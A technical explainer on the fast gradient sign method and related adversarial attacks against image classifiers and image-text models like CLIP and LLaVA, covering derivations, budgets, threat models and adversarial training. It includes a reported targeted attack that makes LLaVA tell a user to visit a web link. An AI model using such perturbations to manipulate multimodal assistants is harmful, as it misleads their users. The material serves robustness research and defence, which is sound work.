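# The Fast Gradient Sign Method on Image-Text Models: How It Works and Where It Falls Short

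## Adversarial examples and image-text models

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image to make a neural network misinterpret it. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, using the gradient of the network's loss to choose each direction. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient describes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Researchers have since applied it to image-text models, which match pictures with captions, describe them or answer questions about them. They use it to test whether a model withstands attack and to make training images that might make the model more resistant.

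An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, δ. The idea is older than deep learning. In a taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for simple spam filters. Interest grew sharply after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a deep network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also mislead a second network trained on different data.

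Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes too small to notice can affect a model's output. If a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, slightly raising every value with a positive weight and slightly lowering every value with a negative weight will all increase the sum. Each change adds almost nothing, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-text models, holds 150,528 values, so the total increase can be large.

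### Budgets and attackers

A digital image usually stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The budget, ε, is the most that any of these values may change, and papers write it as a fraction of the range. In symbols, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞, the max norm or ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any value in the image. The rule does not limit how many pixels change, so an attacker may alter all of them.

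Under a budget of 1/255, a pixel with a red value of 120 may change to 119 or 121, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Under 4/255 it may take any value from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the range. Under 8/255 it may take any value from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3.1%. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes 4/255 as standard for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures in ten classes. Image-text models can fail at smaller budgets than these. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), a survey of defences, notes that 1/255 is enough to make the predictions of CLIP, the best-known such model, collapse.

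The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, because no experiment could then contradict it. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong output (a targeted attack). Most studies count an error only if the model got the image right before the attack, but some count any change of answer.

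A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they can learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. FGSM is a white-box method because it needs the gradient. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, though, and an attacker without access to the target can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers, as it did between the networks of Szegedy and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker has full knowledge, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out.

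They also call max-norm budgets a highly limited picture of real threats. A real attacker has no reason to keep every pixel within four steps of its original value. Still, a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones, though passing does not show that a model is robust in general.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for text. Both embeddings have the same length, so CLIP can treat an image and a sentence as points in one shared space and measure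 how close they are.

CLIP compares an image embedding with a text embedding by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compute it, CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products.

Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns from both right and wrong pairings. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and computes all N × N similarities. The loss is low when the N true pairs have high similarity and the rest have low similarity. It is the average of two losses, one for matching each image to its text and one for matching each text to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step involved more than a billion wrong pairings.

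Cosines lie in a narrow range from −1 to 1, so using them directly would give every option nearly the same probability. CLIP therefore divides them by a temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. CLIP learns T during training, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01 because training otherwise became unstable. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, give 0.01 as the typical setting.

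Once trained, CLIP can classify images into categories for which nobody gave it labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text, or prompt, for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the prompts into embeddings t₁ to t_K, where K is the number of classes. If f(x) is the embedding of image x, the probability of class k is

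$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x), t_k)/T\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(\cos(f(x), t_j)/T\right)}$$

and CLIP picks the class with the highest value. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, without any of that benchmark's 1.28 million training images. Wording matters somewhat. The template "A photo of a {label}." gained 1.3 points on ImageNet over the bare class name, partly because a lone word can be ambiguous: "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete. Retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption, uses the same similarities and simply ranks them.

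The user computes the prompt embeddings once and reuses them for every image. An attack on the image changes only f(x), so the prompt embeddings are fixed targets.

A small change in an image's embedding can change CLIP's classification, as an example with made-up similarities shows. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the dog prompt and 0.24 with the cat prompt, and there are no other classes. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28 and 24. With two classes, only the difference matters, here 4, so the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. Now suppose a perturbation lowers the first similarity to 0.255 and raises the second to 0.265. The difference after dividing by the temperature becomes −1, and the probability of "dog" drops to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. CLIP now classifies the photograph as a cat, although the angle between the embeddings of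 the image and the dog prompt has grown by only about a degree and a half.

Temperature sets how confident the probabilities look and how steep the loss is, but it never changes which class ranks first, so the low temperature does not explain the flip. With T = 1, the same similarities would give 51% before the attack and just under 50% after it, and the answer would still flip.

### How larger models inherit the weakness

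Many chat models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder instead of learning to process pictures from scratch. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the clearest example. CLIP's encoder turns the picture into a set of feature vectors. A trained matrix, called the projection, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Liu and colleagues trained the projection first and then the projection and language model together, but kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this arrangement as the minimal template for such assistants, with a small neural network in place of the single matrix.

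A model built on a frozen image encoder inherits the encoder's flaws. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a simple version of this for a linear projection. If the projection matrix maps no nonzero feature vector to zero, any change in CLIP's features changes the language model's input by at least a fixed positive multiple of the original change's size. The result does not show that the final answer will be wrong, and it does not strictly cover projections with more than one layer.

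Mei and colleagues perturbed images using only the encoder, with no access to the language model, the question or the correct answer. They report that captioning performance fell by 94.5% and question answering by 75.7%. However, a weakness in CLIP may not carry over fully to LLaVA, even though the two models share an encoder. CLIP's zero-shot classification uses a single summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA reads separate vectors for patches of it. Attacks on the summary vector disturbed the patch vectors much less than attacks aimed directly at the patch vectors did, so the most damaging perturbation for one model may not be the most damaging for the other.

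Schlarmann and colleagues tested a defence. They first attacked LLaVA-1.5, a later version, at a budget of 4/255, and its score for captioning photographs from the COCO dataset fell from 115.5 to 3.1. A targeted attack at the same budget made LLaVA respond to a picture of a busy street by telling the user to visit a web link. They then replaced only the encoder, using a copy hardened against attack. The caption score under attack rose to 40.9, but the score on unchanged images fell to 102.4. Because nothing else changed, much of the weakness must lie in the encoder, though the attack still lowered the score considerably after the replacement. All of these attacks took many gradient steps, so these figures do not measure the effect of a single FGSM step.

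### Training and testing against attacks

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training: make adversarial examples against the model's current weights, train on them with the correct labels, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

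Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If training drove the inner maximum close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget could make the model misclassify it.

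In practice nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Training has to rely on some attack that approximates it, and the promise is only as good as the approximation. FGSM is the cheapest candidate, since it takes one step of size ε and stops. The more careful choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD-K, which takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y) \right) \right), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1$$

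The step size is α, and sign(·) keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel value. Π_ε projects the image back into the budget. For the max norm, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The starting point x₀ is either the original image or a random point within the budget. Su and Balogh attack CLIP with ε = 4/255, K = 10 and α = 1/255. With these settings, a pixel value that starts at 120 can reach 124 in four steps and go no further, but it can turn back if the gradient changes sign. FGSM is the case K = 1 with α = ε and no random start, so it has no later steps in which to reverse a change.

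Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They tested small classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, not image-text models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has still become the standard benchmark attack for both kinds of model.

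Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack at a named budget. The attack must be named because it can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Even PGD can miss them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident.

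Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two other kinds of attack, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients. On all but two of more than 50 classifiers, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein then proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

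## How the fast gradient sign method builds a perturbation

FGSM swaps the inner maximisation for an easier problem. It treats the loss as though it changed in a straight line as the pixel values change, and it finds the best perturbation for that simplified loss. The result fits in one formula:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holds one number per pixel value.

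### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient and gᵢ for its entry at pixel value i. Close to the original image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

L(x) does not depend on the perturbation, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

The max norm makes this easy because it limits each value separately. Using the full allowance on one pixel value takes nothing away from the others, so the problem splits into many tiny ones, each with a single unknown. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Adding up these contributions gives the predicted gain in loss:

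$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

The ℓ1 norm, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) reaches the same answer more generally by showing that the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the max norm, meaning that ‖g‖₁ is the largest inner product g can have with any vector whose max norm is 1. If an entry of the gradient is zero, every allowed change to that pixel value is equally good, as *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) notes. The usual convention, sign(0) = 0, leaves that pixel value unchanged.

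For an input with three values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.01, FGSM raises the first and third values by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. The predicted gains in loss are 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005, or 0.0045 in total. Because the sign function discards the sizes of the gradient entries, the third value moves as far as the first, although it contributes only a sixth as much to the gain.

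For a 224 × 224 colour image, the same sum has 150,528 terms, so the predicted gain at ε = 1/255 is 150,528/255, or about 590, times the mean absolute gradient.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the loss by comparison. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. Some changes raise the loss and others lower it, so the predicted gain averages zero. Its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the same image and budget, the standard deviation is about 1.5 times the root-mean-square gradient. If all the entries had the same size, the FGSM gain would be √150,528 ≈ 388 standard deviations above the average for noise.

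Real gradients are uneven, which lowers that figure. In general it equals ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which would be 1 if a single pixel value held the entire gradient. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) use the square of this ratio to measure how many pixel values contribute meaningfully to the gradient.

### Valid pixels, labels and targets

The formula can push a pixel value outside the range that an image can store. A value of 253 would become 257 under a budget of 4/255, so implementations clip it to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine this limit with the budget in one rule, writing X for the original value and X′ for the proposed one, both on the 0–255 scale:

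$$\mathrm{Clip}(X') = \min\{255,\; X + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \varepsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

Clipping removes some of the predicted gain, particularly in very bright or very dark pictures. But if the loss is linear, the clipped image is still the best valid image, because every value has moved as far as it can in the useful direction.

FGSM also needs a label y. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Raising this loss makes the correct class less likely without targeting a particular wrong one. An attacker who does not know the correct label can use the model's own prediction instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend using the prediction for testing as well, because a perturbation built from the true label can contain information about that label.

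For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong answer they want and steps downhill:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{target}})\right)$$

The minus sign is needed because lowering the target's loss raises its probability. A common target is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Targeting the least likely class produces more striking errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Neither the targeted nor the untargeted attack guarantees an error, because the model may still classify the perturbed image correctly.

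### The linearity argument

The derivation does not show that a real network's loss is close enough to linear for the step to work. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for that separately, and offered the same argument as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

The fast gradient sign method starts from the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel value moves by less than the sensor or file format can record.

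Tiny changes to many inputs can add up in a linear model. If the score is w·x, where w is the list of weights, the perturbation that raises the score most under a max-norm limit of ε is ε·sign(w). For an input of n values and weights of average magnitude m, it raises the score by εmn. This increase can grow with n while ε stays fixed, so a linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples.

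The remaining premise is that neural networks behave much like linear models. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. Designers also tune networks with S-shaped sigmoid units to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that an easily computed perturbation designed for a linear model should also impair a neural network's performance.

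The effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if m stays fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) later proved that for many standard architectures, before any training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows only with the square root of the input dimension, so the individual entries shrink as the image gets larger. Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore about doubles the predicted effect. Larger images still favor the attacker, because the predicted effect of random noise stays roughly constant as the image grows.

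The argument may also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. If a perturbation's direction is what matters, adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets, and any large enough perturbation that points sufficiently along the loss gradient should work. Two models that learn similar weights from similar data should then fail on the same images.

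### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested these ideas on image classifiers that did not process text. Their best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single step changed the image too slightly to notice, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues made most of their measurements on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, a linear model whose outputs are converted to probabilities, got 99.9% of the perturbed digits wrong. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is about 64/255, far larger than the values used for photographs. They justified it by noting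 that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, but that ε applies to preprocessed pixel values, so it does not translate directly into a fraction of 255.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports tests of the linearity explanation. As ε increased for an image of a 4, the maxout network's ten class scores changed in long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range. Two simpler models were also tested on the maxout network's adversarial examples. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose confidence fades away from particular points, the figure was 54.3%. These results fit the idea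 that the maxout network behaves much like a linear model, though the 54.3% suggests that linearity is not the only reason models share mistakes.

They then trained a maxout network with equal weight on the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they regenerated as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on unchanged digits improved slightly. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% when ε was added or subtracted at random and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. However, the FGSM-trained network's confidence was still high when it was wrong, averaging 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

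The result mattered because it made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had run a slow optimisation to make each example, whereas FGSM needed only one gradient. But the 17.9% figure measures resistance to the same single-step attack that the network trained on, and single-step training can leave a model defenceless against multi-step attacks.

Another possible problem with the test is that a network might learn to recognise the pattern FGSM adds for each correct label and read the answer from it, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. They checked the 2014 MNIST model and found that it leaked the label for 79 of the 10,000 test images at the worst budget. That is less than 1%, so leaking cannot explain much of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

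### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let b be a constant. The loss is

$$L(x) = \log\left(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b))\right)$$

The quantity y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and the loss always rises as it falls. The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw. A perturbation may alter that positive number, but it cannot alter the signs of the entries, so the uphill direction for each pixel value is the same throughout the budget. FGSM sets δ = −εy·sign(w), which lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. No other perturbation within the budget can lower it further. The worst-case loss is therefore

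$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s. A step of ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% on unchanged digits to 99%.

Even here, the predicted gain of ε‖g‖₁ is too low, because the loss is curved and lies above its tangent. The perturbation is still the best one because the gradient's signs never change. More generally, if each entry of a model's gradient keeps its sign throughout the budget, moving every pixel value to its limit in that direction gives the highest loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) gives a stricter condition that is easier to measure. This condition, local linearity, requires the gradient to stay constant throughout the budget, and it guarantees that both the perturbation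 and the predicted gain are right.

### Where the loss curves

The FGSM step can fail even with a single pixel value. Suppose a change of δ alters the loss by δ − 2δ², and δ may range from −1 to 1. The slope at zero is 1, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, where the linear estimate of the increase in loss is 1. The actual change is 1 − 2 = −1, so the attack leaves the loss lower than it was on the original image. The loss is highest at δ = 0.25, where it is 0.125 above its original value, and any step longer than 0.5 brings it below that value.

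Repeated small steps avoid this mistake. With a step size of 0.1, PGD starting from zero moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The slope is negative at 0.3, so PGD steps back to 0.2 and then alternates between the two points. Both points raise the loss by 0.12, close to the maximum increase of 0.125.

For a whole image, the next term of the Taylor expansion describes the same effect:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

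H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the input. Halving the perturbation halves the predicted increase in loss but cuts the curvature term to a quarter, so the linear approximation improves as the budget shrinks. Mądry and colleagues observed this in their classifiers of digits and small images. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those of PGD. At larger budgets, the perturbations that PGD found aligned less well with the original gradient, and some had a negative inner product with it, so a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss.

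Lengthening the step also has a limited effect on large photograph classifiers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that had received no adversarial training. In their physical-world paper, FGSM roughly halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about level up to 32/255. In their paper on training at scale, they aimed a single step at the least likely class. Accuracy was 78.4% on unchanged images, 30.8% at 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. A linear loss would have risen eight times as much at 16/255 as at 2/255, yet the longest step was slightly less effective than the two middle ones.

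Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3. The average cosine between them was 0.13, where a perfectly linear loss would give 1. If both perturbations moved every pixel value to its limit, a cosine of 0.13 would mean they moved only about 56% of the values in the same direction, compared with about half for two unrelated perturbations. Over many thousands of pixel values, that small excess still makes a single step quite effective, but it leaves plenty of room for a multi-step attack to do better.

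These results weaken the linearity argument but do not overturn its main claim. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, which contradicts the strictest form of the argument, and that the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. However, the gradient may change very little from one region to the next, and FGSM only needs the loss to be roughly linear over the budget.

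Linearity is also not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the boundary between two classes must be tilted so that it lies close to the data. A linear classifier with a boundary far from every image would withstand small changes. Reducing linearity does not reliably help either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites earlier findings that less linear classifiers are no more robust and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity.

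*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step can be enough for two-layer networks with random weights, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers deeper ones. Both results concern untrained networks, so they show that ordinary architectures are vulnerable to one step before training, but not whether they remain vulnerable afterward. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a reasonable middle position, in which standard classifiers look linear at very small scales but not entirely so at the distances over which attacks operate. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that one step, which takes little compute, can break an undefended classifier. This shows that the loss rises along the FGSM direction, but a curved loss can also do that, so it does not show that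 the step comes near the worst case.

### Related ways to perturb an image

Several other perturbations resemble FGSM and sometimes have similar names. The table compares them on the three-value example, assuming a linear loss with gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.01.

| Perturbation | Rule | Average gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε in the direction of each gradient sign | 0.0045 |
| Random noise | ε up or down by coin toss | 0 |
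| ℓ2 step, scaled to fit the budget | Proportional to the gradient; largest change is ε | 0.0034 |
| Random start, Tramèr and colleagues | ε/2 by coin toss, then ε/2 along the new gradient signs | 0.0023 |
| Random start, Wong and colleagues | Uniform random start, then 1.25ε along the new gradient signs, clipped to the budget | 0.0039 |
| PGD with enough steps to reach the limit | Repeated small sign steps, clipped to the budget | 0.0045 |

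An ℓ2 gradient step limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. The best perturbation is then proportional to the gradient (*Multiple Perturbation Attack*, 2022), so pixel values with larger gradients change more. FGSM's perturbation in the example has a length of 0.01 × √3, or about 0.0173. An ℓ2 step of that length would raise the loss by 0.0055, more than FGSM does, but it would change the first value by 0.016, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 per value. Scaling the step down to fit that limit would change the second and third values by less than half the allowed amount. If the limit is on the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ1 norm, the best step changes only the value with the largest gradient.

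Mehouachi and Jabari give a formula that connects the ℓ2 step with FGSM. It uses the ℓp norms, a family of measures in which p = 2 gives ordinary length and larger values of p come closer to the max norm. As p grows, the best step depends less on the sizes of the gradient entries, until only their signs matter. Because FGSM uses only the signs, a slight change in a gradient entry near zero can flip its sign and move that pixel value from one end of its allowance to the other, while the same change would barely affect an ℓ2 step.

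Random-start FGSM moves the image at random, then computes the gradient at the new point. Tramèr and colleagues add or subtract α at random and use the remaining ε − α for the gradient step, so the total change cannot exceed the budget ε. They set α to half of ε in their experiments. Wong and colleagues start from a point drawn uniformly within the budget, take a step of size α and clip the result to the budget. For a budget of 8/255, they recommend α = 10/255, or 1.25 times ε.

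On a linear loss, a random start can only reduce FGSM's gain. The version with α = ε/2 achieves half of that gain on average, because the random half of the movement contributes nothing. The version of Wong and colleagues achieves about 86%. So if a random start makes an attack stronger, the loss must be curved. Tramèr and colleagues found such an improvement on the undefended Inception v3, with a budget of 16/256 and steps aimed at the least likely class. One ordinary step produced an error rate of 69.6%, and a random step followed by a gradient step produced 80.0%. They attribute this to the loss being less smooth right next to the original image, where the gradient can point in a misleading direction. Two gradient steps without a random start produced an error rate of 86.3%.

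A random start also tends to shorten the perturbation, because many values end up inside the budget instead of at its edge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived a formula for the typical length, which gives about 89% of FGSM's length for the settings Wong and colleagues used. With a budget of 8/255, that is equivalent to a plain FGSM step of roughly 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts help in training because shorter perturbations improve the linear approximation, and that the randomness itself is unimportant.

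PGD and FGSM would reach the same perturbation on a linear loss, because every small step would point in the same direction and clipping would stop each pixel value at its limit. PGD's advantage therefore comes entirely from recomputing the gradient as the image changes, which requires an extra gradient for every extra step. An early version, which Kurakin and colleagues called the basic iterative method, starts from the original image and changes each value by 1/255 at each step. At a budget of 16/255, it takes 20 steps, four more than a value needs to reach its limit.

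## Applying the step to an image-text model

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so its loss needs only an image and a label. An image-text model has no such list, so an attacker using FGSM has to choose the texts to pair with the image and a loss that scores the match. The formula for the step stays the same, but either choice can change the signs of the gradient, and therefore the perturbation.

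### From pixels to a loss and back

On CLIP with class prompts, one FGSM step goes like this:

1. Resize and crop the picture to the encoder's input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and divide the stored values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Normalise each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean, m, and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, s.
3. Run the image encoder to get the embedding f(x), and compute its cosine similarity with each prompt embedding, t₁ to t_K.
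4. Divide the similarities by the temperature, T, turn them into probabilities and compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, y.
5. Work backwards from the loss to the pixels with the chain rule (backpropagation) to get the gradient, keeping all the weights fixed.
6. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, and clip the result to the valid range.

The gradient in step 5 has a simple form. Write c_k for the cosine similarity between the image and prompt k. Then

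$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left( \nabla_x c_k - \nabla_x c_y \right)$$

This follows from the usual derivative of cross-entropy, which *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) writes out for a loss with a temperature. Each term pushes the image towards one wrong prompt and away from the correct one, weighted by the probability CLIP gives the wrong prompt.

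In the earlier made-up example, CLIP classifies a photograph as a dog with 98% probability and a cat with 1.8%. At T = 0.01, the gradient is 0.018/0.01 = 1.8 times the difference between the cat gradient and the dog gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't affect the step. Each pixel value moves in whichever direction raises the cat similarity relative to the dog similarity.

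### Converting the budget

The encoder's actual input is the normalised image, u = (x − m)/s, so it is often convenient to take the gradient there. The signs do not change, because s is positive and the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/s. The length of the step does change. A shift of ε on the 0–1 scale is a shift of ε/s after normalisation, so the step becomes

$$u_{\mathrm{adv}} = u + \frac{\varepsilon}{s} \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_u L\right)$$

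with a separate s for each colour channel. The valid range also changes, from 0 and 1 to −m/s and (1 − m)/s.

Forgetting the conversion is an easy mistake, and it makes the model look more robust than it is. If s were 0.25, a step of 4/255 in normalised units would change the real pixel values by only 1/255. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to treat normalisation as the model's first layer and take the step on the 0–1 scale.

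It also matters whether the attacker alters the picture before or after resizing, because ε limits the change to each value in the altered picture. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked most of their classification datasets at 224 by 224 pixels but kept CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original sizes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, a 49th of the number in a 224 by 224 image, so the attacker has far fewer values to change at the same ε.

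### Temperature and the sign

With two classes, the sum in the gradient formula has a single term. Temperature changes only the positive factor multiplying that term, so the gradient's signs, and therefore the FGSM perturbation, are the same at every temperature.

With three or more classes, temperature also affects the relative weights of the wrong classes. The ratio of wrong class j's weight to wrong class k's is exp((c_j − c_k)/T). A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the closest wrong class, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

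Suppose the dog photograph has similarities of 0.28 with "dog", 0.24 with "cat" and 0.22 with "horse", and that raising one pixel value doesn't change the dog similarity, raises the cat similarity by one tiny unit and lowers the horse similarity by three. At T = 0.01, the cat similarity has e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight in the gradient as the horse similarity. The loss therefore rises with the pixel value (7.4 − 3 is positive), and FGSM raises it. At T = 1, the two weights are almost equal, so the larger change in the horse similarity outweighs the change in the cat similarity, and FGSM lowers the pixel value. The direction of the step changes at a temperature of about 0.018, which lies between CLIP's starting value of 0.07 and its typical trained value of 0.01.

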